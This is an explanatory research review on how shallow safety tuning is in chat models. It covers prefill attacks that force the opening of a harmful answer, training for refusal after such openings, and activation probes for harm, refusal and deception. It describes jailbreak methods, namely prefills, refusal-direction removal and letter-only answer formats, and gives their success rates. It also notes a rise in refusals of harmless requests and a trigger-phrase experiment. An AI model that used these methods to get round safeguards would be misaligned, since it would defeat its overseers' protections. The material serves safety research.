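Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal usually comes in the opening words. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). Researchers can force a different opening to find out how the training affected the rest of the reply. Safety depth is how far into a reply, in tokens, safety tuning still changes what the model is likely to write.

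### Measuring depth token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with the base models behind them, which had no safety tuning:

1. They took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with disabled safeguards write a harmful answer to each.
2. They ran the chat model and its base model over each request and answer by teacher forcing.
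3. At each position in the answer, they recorded both models' predictions for the next token, given the same text so far.
4. They computed the KL divergence between the two predictions and averaged it over the answers.

For position $t$ of an answer $y$ to a request $c$, this gives

$$D_t = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

In both families, $D_t$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 later.

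This measurement relies on forced text, since another model wrote the harmful answers and the chat models would almost never write them. The KL divergence between two models' whole replies is a sum of terms like $D_t$, but each term is averaged over openings that the chat model writes itself. Qi and colleagues' curve uses openings from the harmful answers instead, so at position 50 it shows how training changed the model's predictions in a state the model hardly ever reaches.

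A low $D_t$ can also hide a real difference in behaviour. Suppose that at the start of each new sentence in a harmful answer, the chat model has a 10% chance of breaking off to refuse and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The KL divergence at that point is about 0.37 nats. If a sentence starts every 20 tokens and the models agree everywhere else, the average is below 0.02 nats per token, too small to see on most graphs. Yet the chat model would have a 65% chance of breaking off within ten sentences.

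High values are ambiguous too, because safety training changes a model's style as well as its safety. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model still considered more probable than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little explicitly harmful content. When they penalised these tokens during generation, in proportion to the gap between the models, the rate of harmful continuations after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The chat model's predictions therefore still seem to have leaned away from the harmful answer, but too weakly to change the outcome. Four tokens is a very short prefill, so this result shows little about predictions hundreds of tokens into a response.

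### What models do after a forced opening

Letting the model continue from forced text is a more direct test. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were forced, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content for 42.1% of Qi and colleagues' requests, up from almost none without forcing. The rate was 51.5% with ten forced tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the rise came within the first five.

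Qi and colleagues also forced the base models to open their replies with a refusal. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into compliance a few words later, and the base models had already learned this pattern. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe just by making refusal openings more likely.

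Protecting the opening of a response was also enough to preserve most refusals when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on harmful examples. Without that protection, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a penalty for changing the model's predictions, made much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest, the rate reached only 4.6%.

These are old models, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in newer ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using longer forced passages. They obtained harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, forced the first part of each on a model, and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On one set of requests, 25 forced tokens cut the refusal rates of ordinary chat models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, from about 100% to below 10%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4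 fell somewhat more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 forced tokens and between roughly 0% and 15% after longer passages of up to 2,500 tokens.

These rates count only refusals within the first 60 tokens, so a model that changes the subject or refuses later counts as not refusing. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge whether the whole output was harmful, so subtracting their figures from 100% wouldn't give these rates. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on Anthropic's newest models, which no longer accept prefills. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that prefills could lead all 50 open-weight models they tested, from six providers, into harmful replies.

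### Why tuning stays near the start

Qi and colleagues blame the examples that models train on. People who write replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer from which it could learn to turn back. If it starts to comply once in every 100,000 replies to harmful requests, a million such replies contain about ten chances to learn this.

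Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes this more precise. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the expected harm, and Young shows that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment, splits into one term for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\, E[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

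The covariance is over the possible next tokens. At the first token, the choice between a refusal and an agreeable opening might move the expected harm from 0 to 0.9, so that position can contribute a lot to the gradient. Fifty tokens into a harmful answer, every likely next token may leave the expected harm at 0.9. The covariance is then zero, and that position contributes nothing. Young calls the point after which a reply's harm is settled the "harm horizon" and proves that no position beyond it contributes to the gradient.

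The average over $y_{<t}$ also captures Qi and colleagues' explanation. The average is over openings the model writes itself, so an opening with a probability of 1 in 100,000 gets a weight of 1/100,000, however much the model could learn from it.

Young's conclusion that standard training objectives can't produce deep safety, however well the optimisation works, seems too strong. The harm horizon depends on the model, because the harm is settled early only if the model never switches to refusing partway through. If it did so even occasionally, later tokens would change the expected harm, and training could reinforce the ones that led to a refusal. Young also treats the parameters for each position as separate when working out where training ends up. A real model uses the same weights for every prediction, so what it learns at the first token could carry over to the fiftieth.

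*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different reason, which concerns training on supplied replies. When a model is trained to predict a token to which it already gives probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is 90 times larger at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.99$. After "I cannot fulfill your request", a base model may already predict the rest of a refusal so well that training changes little there.

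Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They assume that:

- after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training replies a probability close to 1
- the model's scores and probabilities change smoothly as its weights change, within fixed bounds
- the gradient of the training objective has a maximum size
- the learning rate is small enough for the number of training steps.

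Under these conditions, the tuned model's predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's.

The theorem depends heavily on two of these assumptions. One is the limit on the learning rate, which tightens as the number of steps grows and so restricts how far the weights can move in total. The other is about how certain the continuations are, and the ones that Lyu and colleagues measured were far from certain. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions of both refusals and harmful answers, but only to about 0.5. At that level the push is still 0.5, a little over half its size at $p = 0.1$. Lyu and colleagues describe the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. The theorem identifies a plausible cause of shallow tuning, but it doesn't show that the cause is large enough to explain what Qi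 and colleagues found.

Bach and colleagues offer a looser argument that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal. All these explanations suggest fixing the problem by putting the model into the states it would otherwise miss and training it there.

### Training for deeper refusal

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, the researchers forced between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. With five forced tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Training also increased the KL divergence from the base model at later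 token positions. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Young's mathematics suggests why this works and where it should stop working. Young adds a penalty for failing to turn back after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal model under this penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a refusal word. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the base model would turn back 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. Adding 5 raises the chance to 60%. If the penalty shrinks by 1% with each token, the amount added falls to about 1.8 by token 100, and the chance to 6%. By token 500 the chance is back to about 1%. The result also applies only to the kinds of opening included in training.

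Zhang and colleagues saw a decline of this kind in two models trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After 500 forced tokens, five times the longest opening in the original method, these models refused about 40% of the time. Ordinary chat models almost never refused at that depth, so the trained models had learned something that extended beyond their training examples. But it was easy to erase, since fine-tuning one of them on ordinary instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%.

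Position is also not the only thing that matters. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, so that the reply had begun safely. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and measured how often it went on to write harmful content:

| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
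|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Resuming a refusal after a harmful passage | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With only ordinary training, a refusal at the start gave almost no protection once harmful text followed it. The models seem to respond more to the latest text than to the number of tokens before it. Training on harmful openings helped with harmful passages inside refusals, but less than training on those passages directly.

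*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports deeper effects without training models to recover from forced harmful openings. Kumar, Smith and Yadav took three open-weight models whose safety training had been removed and trained them by direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones. After each stage, they also updated the reference model, a normally fixed copy that this kind of training tries to keep the model close to. To measure depth, they recorded how far training had lowered the log probability of each token in unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token became about 27 times less likely with the standard method and about 8,000 times less likely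 with the staged one.

The standard method's 3.3 is already hard to reconcile with a strong version of Lyu and colleagues' account, in which predictions this late should barely change. It is less clear that the staged method's advantage comes from reaching deeper into the reply. The total reduction over the whole reply rose about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold rise between tokens 20 and 100. So the staged method seems to have strengthened the effect throughout the reply instead of shifting it towards later tokens, perhaps because each new reference model let the weights move further. Lowering the probability of one harmful wording doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model could choose another. But the success rate of prefills did fall, from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% in LLaMA-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi-1.5-9B.

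*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method for models that reason before they answer. Researchers start the model off with flawed reasoning, which it has to override to reach a safe and helpful answer. This trains the model on states that its own replies would rarely reach.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instead make use of the shallowness. Before each reply, their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse, every reply that followed was safe, even before training. On five tests in which users spread a harmful request over several messages, training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.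 But the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests it refused also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. These tests let the model write its own decision, so they don't show what it would do if somebody forced text beyond that point.

### A thin layer or a gap in coverage

These results can be read in two ways. One is that safety tuning is a thin layer over the model's real character, and forcing a few words exposes what is underneath. The other is that refusing at the start of a reply is a real disposition, and forcing shows only that it doesn't extend to states the model rarely enters.

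*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) comes close to the thin-layer reading, arguing that safety training merely makes existing refusal behaviour more likely and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. The evidence supports the second claim well, since a model can't continue a harmful answer in useful detail unless it is able to write one. But being able to write harmful content doesn't make a model disposed to do so, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is clearly disposed to refuse when it writes its own replies.

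Forced refusals on base models also pose a problem for the thin-layer reading. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on its own and 2.1% of the time after a forced refusal. If continuing a harmful opening shows that a chat model is harmful underneath, then continuing a refusal should show that this base model is safe underneath, even though it usually gives harmful answers on its own. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of model continue the text they are given. Kwon's comparison with a base model similarly suggested that a prefill works through ordinary continuation and not by defeating a mechanism specific to safety.

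The best evidence for the coverage reading comes from Zhang and colleagues. They interrupted harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then let the model continue. After 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% without the marker. When the researchers approximated the marker with an extra assistant message for Claude Sonnet 4, its refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every depth tested. The harmful text was still in the context, so that text hadn't removed the tendency to refuse. The model needed a point that looked like the start of a reply, where its training had taught it to refuse. The marker also worked best on models with strong ordinary refusals, which is what we would expect if it restores the same disposition. But the odd format may have contributed, since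 a marker in the middle of a sentence could signal that something is wrong.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changed how the models computed refusals internally. The word "layer" can therefore also mislead by suggesting a single structure on top of the rest of the model. How many tokens into a response safety tuning reaches is a separate question from how deep in the network it reaches, and the activations of a model that is continuing a harmful answer may still encode that the answer is harmful.

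The thin-layer reading is right that some of this training is easily undone. Besides removing the refusals that vanished after 50 steps, harmless training can weaken ordinary refusals at the start of a reply. Fine-tuning on one of three harmless tasks raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to between 3.3% and 23.4%, depending on the task, although the Gemma model that Qi and colleagues tested stayed below 3%. Models can also give harmful answers without forced text. Repeated sampling from Llama-2-7B-Chat under varied settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests, and training on recovery examples cut this to 11.3%. Such settings can make unlikely words much more common than in normal use, but the results show that a model's behavior after a bad opening can affect replies it writes entirely by itself.

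On the present evidence, the coverage reading explains refusal better, but further tests could count against it. One test would force harmless but out-of-character text, matched with the harmful openings for length and surprise. If models quickly abandoned the harmless text but kept to the harmful text, ordinary continuation would no longer be a sufficient explanation. Another test would follow the model after the forced reply. A model that is harmful underneath might bring up harmful material again in later turns or unrelated tasks, whereas a model with a gap in its safety tuning should behave normally once it has a fresh start. This test would need a harmless forced reply for comparison, because a harmful answer in the history can itself lead the model to write more harmful text.

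As with other lapses, the most informative comparison would resample continuations from harmful openings that the model wrote by itself and from forced openings to the same requests. If the model switched to refusing equally often in both cases, the forced results would be a good estimate of how it behaves after the rare harmful openings it writes itself. If it switched more often after its own openings, the forced results would overstate the danger. The test is more practical for models that refuse less reliably, because they produce more of these openings.

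## What activations show while a model continues a forced harmful answer

While a model continues a forced harmful answer, its activations may still mark the request or the answer as harmful. Researchers have looked for such signals at several points in the conversation, and the results depend heavily on where they looked.

### A harm score that a prefill cannot change

Kwon trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activation at the last prompt token. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in each of four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon then opened each reply with a short agreeable phrase and let the model continue. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 3%. Yet the harmful requests that the model complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

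Since a prefill can't change prompt-side states, the score had to be the same with or without one. Kwon also compared these scores with those of refused requests, which averaged 0.966. But the model refused almost no requests after the prefill, so the refused group had to come from runs without one. Both groups came from the same collection and were read at the same point, so their similar scores are unsurprising.

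The models represent these requests differently from ordinary ones, so the prefill's effect isn't limited to requests they represent as harmless. The harm score also partly predicts whether a model will refuse or comply. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and the harm score predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best one. The length of the request and the number of alarming words in it predicted almost nothing. A probe trained directly on whether the model refused or complied reached about 0.85, though 70 requests is a small sample for such a probe.

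The evidence that the score measures harm is weaker. Kwon trained the probe on one collection of harmful requests and another of ordinary instructions, which differ in phrasing as well as content, so the probe could have learned either difference. Alarming words don't explain the score, since harmful requests with and without them both averaged 0.98. But on a separate test, harmful requests averaged only 0.49 and harmless requests that sound dangerous averaged 0.21, with an AUROC of 0.79.

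Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using the same two collections. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. The probes still classed about three quarters of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classed between 83% and nearly 100% of them as harmless. So such a probe can depend mostly on how people typically phrase harmful requests. Kwon's comparison of requests with and without alarming words doesn't rule this out, because both groups came from the same collection and share its phrasing.

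### Restoring refusal during the reply

To find out where the prefill takes effect, Kwon added the probe's harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at chosen positions across the prefill and the next 18 tokens, then counted refusals.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

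Kwon concludes that the prefill has its effect in an early window of the reply, but only the early window included the prefill. In a follow-up, Kwon added the direction only to tokens that the model had generated, and refusals stayed at or below 3%, compared with 57% when the early window included the prefill. So changing how the model represents the forced words seems to matter most. The late window was also only about eight tokens into the model's own continuation, so this experiment is weak evidence about harmful answers that are already hundreds of tokens long.

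Any large disturbance might change a model's behavior, so Kwon needed controls. In an early version of the experiment, replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests brought refusals back to 100%. Replacing it with the average for harmless requests did the same, so harm did not explain the result.

Adding only the harm direction passed a stricter test, a comparison with random directions of the same size. At one setting, it restored refusal for 48% of requests, while the random directions did so for 14% on average. At another, the figures were 33% and 16%. About a third to a half of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The effect also fell from 50% to 21% when the model sampled its replies instead of always choosing the most likely token.

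A different vector worked better. Kwon averaged the activations over the early part of the model's ordinary refusals, subtracted the average over the early part of prefilled replies, and added the difference to the activations during new prefilled replies. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74%, while random vectors had no effect. Because this vector includes every difference between writing a refusal and writing a compliant answer, the result shows that putting a model into a refusing state makes it refuse, but not that the prefilled model had been holding back a judgment about harm.

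### Evidence for ordinary continuation

A prefill might disable a safety mechanism, or the model might continue the forced words as it would any other text. Kwon tested this by blocking the model's attention to the prefill while it generated its next few tokens. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

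Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no safety tuning to disable. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. In a larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The base models relied on the forced words much as the chat model did, which supports the simpler explanation.

Safety tuning did affect what the model predicted once it could no longer draw on the prefill. In the chat model, 24% of the probability lost by the compliant continuation moved to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't say whether this reflects a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or just a learned habit of refusing when nothing else is driving the output.

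Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two small chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the prefill was less effective, lowering refusals from 98% to 24%. Blocking attention to the prefill removed the remaining harmful content but didn't bring refusals back. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, the prefill lowered refusals from 100% to 15% and harm scores were again high, but this doesn't show how the prefill worked. The largest current models could behave differently.

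### Why the reading depends on the position

Readings at reply tokens are harder to interpret because they depend on the forced words. At the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's reply, the reading along the harm direction was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with the agreeable prefill. Kwon treats the drop as an effect of the words at that position, not as a sign that the prefill weakened the model's sense of harm, because an opening that introduced a harmless fun fact pushed the reading even lower, to −0.82.

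Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using a model's activations partway through a reply. They cut each answer at intervals of 25 tokens, up to a length of 500. Some probes used the activation at the last token before the cut. Others used the activation at a token from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted at the cut. Across several model families, the probes on the marker were more than 99.5% accurate, while those on the last reply token did substantially worse at every layer.

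Much of this gap probably comes from what the model is predicting at each position. The last reply token may be a comma or half a word, and its activation is mainly used to predict the next word in the answer. At the marker, the model is about to start a new reply, and the first word depends heavily on whether the conversation is harmful. The marker is also the same token every time, which removes irrelevant variation. That can't be the whole explanation, because an inserted line break is also always the same and worked much less well.

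The separation between harmful and harmless examples also depends on the length of the reply so far. In two-dimensional maps of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the two overlapped at the start of the reply. As the answer grew longer, they separated at the inserted marker but became more mixed at the last reply token. The separation at the marker is unsurprising, since 500 tokens of a harmful answer are easier to classify than none. The data may explain why the examples overlapped at the start even though Kwon found a near-perfect AUROC at the last prompt token. Kwon's harmful requests were direct, while Zhang and colleagues drew part of their data from a collection that includes disguised ones. A two-dimensional map also discards most of the information that a probe could use.

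The source of the texts may have inflated the 99.5%. All the harmful answers came from a GPT model whose safeguards the researchers had removed by fine-tuning, and the harmless ones came from other datasets. A probe could therefore score well by recognising that model's style. It could do this at both positions, so style doesn't explain the gap between them.

Style alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the probe also worked when the tested model wrote the harmful reply itself. Checking the marker every 25 tokens cut the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt on Gemma-2-9B from above 50% to 2%. The probe flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In these tests, the probe could also have been responding to the request, which was still in the context.

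Inserting the marker also creates a new state, because a model that is simply continuing the answer never processes that marker. The reading therefore shows that the model can work out from the context that something is wrong, but not that it had done so while predicting the next word.

The results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) shouldn't count as evidence that the first few reply tokens are enough, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper originally reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 across seven models for a probe on the first five tokens generated after a prefill.

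Results from this design would have been hard to interpret even if the code had been correct. On several models, the selected probe used activations from the first layer, which contain little information beyond the current word and its near neighbours. Mitra suspected that such probes were detecting stock phrases from the prefills. If every harmful example follows an agreeable forced opening and no harmless example does, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly without any information about harm.

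### Harmfulness and refusal at reply tokens

A model could represent an answer as harmful without being close to refusing, so some researchers measure the two separately. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals, harmful answers and ordinary answers to harmless requests. They got the harmful answers by removing a refusal direction from the model's activations, so the model wrote them itself, though not in its normal state.

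The harm direction was the average activation for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction was the average activation for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely related at layer 12 of 32 but nearly at right angles at layer 27. At layer 27, each still pointed roughly the same way as the direction for the same property found at the prompt.

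Chua and colleagues then looked at replies to successful jailbreaks. For some jailbreak prompts, the readings for harm were low before the reply began but rose once the model was writing harmful text. The researchers conclude that the model recognises what it is producing but fails to act on that recognition.

The reply-side harm direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text, though, so a high reading may mean only that the words are harmful. The refusal direction has a similar weakness because it comes from comparing text that refuses with text that doesn't. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of jailbreak at the token where the readings peaked, which favours high values. The prompt-side directions agree with the reply-side ones, which is some evidence that the readings don't just reflect wording. But reply tokens can draw on the request, so the reply-side direction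 might partly be picking up the request again.

### A late drop in refusal scores

Some models give a harmful answer after reasoning that seems likely to end in a refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it throughout models' reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

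The probe behind the "refusal score" may have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than refusal, because the refusals in its training data answered harmful requests while the ordinary answers came from a general chat collection. If so, a high score in the middle of the reasoning would mean only that the model was discussing something harmful. The switch from that subject to fixed formatting could explain part of the drop at the end, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because better-aligned models also have closing tokens and don't show a similar drop.

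Yin and colleagues also linked the drop to behaviour. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the researchers identified heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced its closing marker, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. Forcing an early end therefore made these models look safer than they were when they reasoned at their usual length.

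### When the format leaves no room for refusal

A required answer format can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a standard test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question both as multiple choice, with an instruction to give only a letter, and as an open question. Llama almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions it usually refused in open form. The models also chose the right letter about as often on these questions as on ones they never refused.

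Unlike a prefill, a multiple-choice instruction is part of the prompt, so it can change the model's activations on the prompt. In Llama, activations for the usually refused questions had a cosine of about 0.11 with the refusal direction in open form and 0.04 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless questions. The multiple-choice format therefore moved the model's state away from refusal before it wrote anything. Epifantsev and colleagues measured refusal but not harm, so the model may still have represented the subject as dangerous.

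The instruction to give only a letter had more effect than the list of options. On questions that Llama usually refuses, with the options but not the instruction, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. Some of that drop is ordinary format-following, since a model told to write one letter should be less likely to open with any other word.

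To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. The effect in Llama was small, and refusal didn't return in Qwen3-8B. The behavioural result is stronger, and it means a multiple-choice score can measure what a model knows about a dangerous subject but not whether it would share that knowledge in answer to an open-ended question.

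Cappelletti and colleagues forced the answer format with a prefill instead. Comparing the two methods on the same hazardous questions would show how much of the suppression happens before the reply and how much comes from limiting the reply to a single letter.

### Does the model know that its answer is harmful?

Zhang et al. and Chua et al. both describe models as knowing that what they are writing is harmful. This is well supported in the sense that the activations contain enough information to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, at least on the texts tested. But a model processes everything in its context, so its activations would probably contain similar information about a harmful passage in a novel or a user's message. A stronger claim would be that the model represents the harmful answer as its own conduct, or that this information affects whether it continues.

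The first control is a classifier that has no access to the model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifiers were more than 95% accurate on most pairs of familiar datasets, close to the probes' results. If a similar classifier can separate the forced answers, a high probe score doesn't show that the model has made any special judgment. A stronger control would train probes on a base model, or an unrelated one, using the same texts. If those probes did equally well, that would suggest ordinary reading comprehension. Kwon's base-model experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested how prefills work, not how well harm can be read from a base model.

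Researchers should also vary the request and the reply separately. Kwon wrote 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for help getting into a locked phone, along with versions that made the user's purpose clear. If the same answer were forced after the innocent and harmful versions, a classifier that sees only the answer couldn't distinguish them. If the harm reading still changed, the model would be combining the answer with its context. Forcing a harmless answer after a harmful request would test whether the reading reflects only the request.

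Neither test shows whether the model treats the answer as its own. To test that, researchers could put the same words in another speaker's turn. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studies a direction for harm done to the model, includes a similar role swap. The assistant says the user's original lines, and the researchers read the activations where the user is about to reply. Without the swap, it would be unclear whether the direction represents harm to the model, to the assistant character or to whoever speaks next.

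A model may still process text as the assistant's after it has been moved to another speaker's turn. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of roles followed the style of the text more than the tags around it. False labels had especially little effect on text in an assistant's style. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested went by the label when asked who had written a text, so the result may depend on the model and the measure. A careful swap would therefore also rewrite the passage in the new speaker's style and use a separate probe to check that the model represents it as that speaker's.

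Even then, an unchanged reading wouldn't prove that the probe was only classifying text. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias linked to the assistant's own preferences also appeared while the model was processing the user's turn, so a model might apply the assistant's values to everything it reads. In the OLMo 32B models, this bias emerged with direct preference optimisation. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training would help, because a harm reading that appears only when the model learns to refuse would be more closely tied to its dispositions than one already present in the base model.

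The reading may also depend on the model's role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. As the model processed each side in turn, its representations of which statements were factual flipped back and forth. Scripted conversations and ones the model had taken part in shifted its representations in similar ways, which is somewhat reassuring for research with forced text. But a forced harmful answer may put the model in the role of a character who gives such answers, so a low harm reading could reflect that role rather than a failure to understand the text.

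To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need cases where it sometimes stops and sometimes continues. They could choose forced answers that a separate model rates as equally harmful, have the tested model continue each one many times, and check whether the harm reading from its activations predicts how often it stops. Kwon's weaker prefill was a small step toward this test, although it used readings of the request. Researchers could then remove the harm direction at the reply tokens. If the model stopped less often than when random directions were removed, but remained fluent and just as likely to refuse for other reasons, the harm signal would be part of what determines whether it continues.

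## Whether probes built on forced responses detect the model's own behaviour

A probe for harmful content can do well by recognising harmful words. Deception is harder to detect, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another. Lies that a model tells on its own are also scarce, so researchers often build lie detectors by counterfactual probing, using replies they wrote or requested, and hope the detectors will also work on natural lies.

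### How a forced lie becomes a detector

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher writes an honest and a deceptive reply to each of a few hundred questions. The replies differ in their words, so a probe could learn the vocabulary of the lies.
2. The researcher runs the model over every reply by teacher forcing. The model might have given the honest reply anyway but would rarely have given the deceptive one, so a probe could learn how foreign a reply is.
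3. The researcher chooses some tokens and averages the activations over them. An average over the whole reply includes every telling word. A token just before the false claim may instead reflect what the model expects to come next.
4. The researcher fits a linear classifier, which uses whatever separates the two groups most easily, whether or not it has to do with lying.
5. The researcher sets a threshold and applies the classifier to replies that the model writes itself.

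The probe is meant to detect the model's stance, meaning whether the model represents what it is writing as false. But in the training pairs, stance, wording and foreignness change together. Suppose that wording adds 0.5 to a reply's score, foreignness 0.3 and stance 0.2 (the figures are invented). Every forced lie then scores 1 and every honest reply scores 0, so the probe's AUROC is perfect. If the model then tells its own lie in words unlike those of the training lies, only stance contributes and the score is 0.2. An honest reply written by another model scores 0.3. The probe therefore ranks the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie, and testing it on more pairs of the original kind would not reveal this error.

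One informal experiment, too small to settle much, illustrates the third step. The experimenter told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answer with a hostile phrase whenever the question contained a trigger. The experimenter made forced examples by adding the phrase to ordinary answers to questions without the trigger. A probe trained on averages over whole replies recognised the model's own hostile replies perfectly, probably by detecting the phrase.

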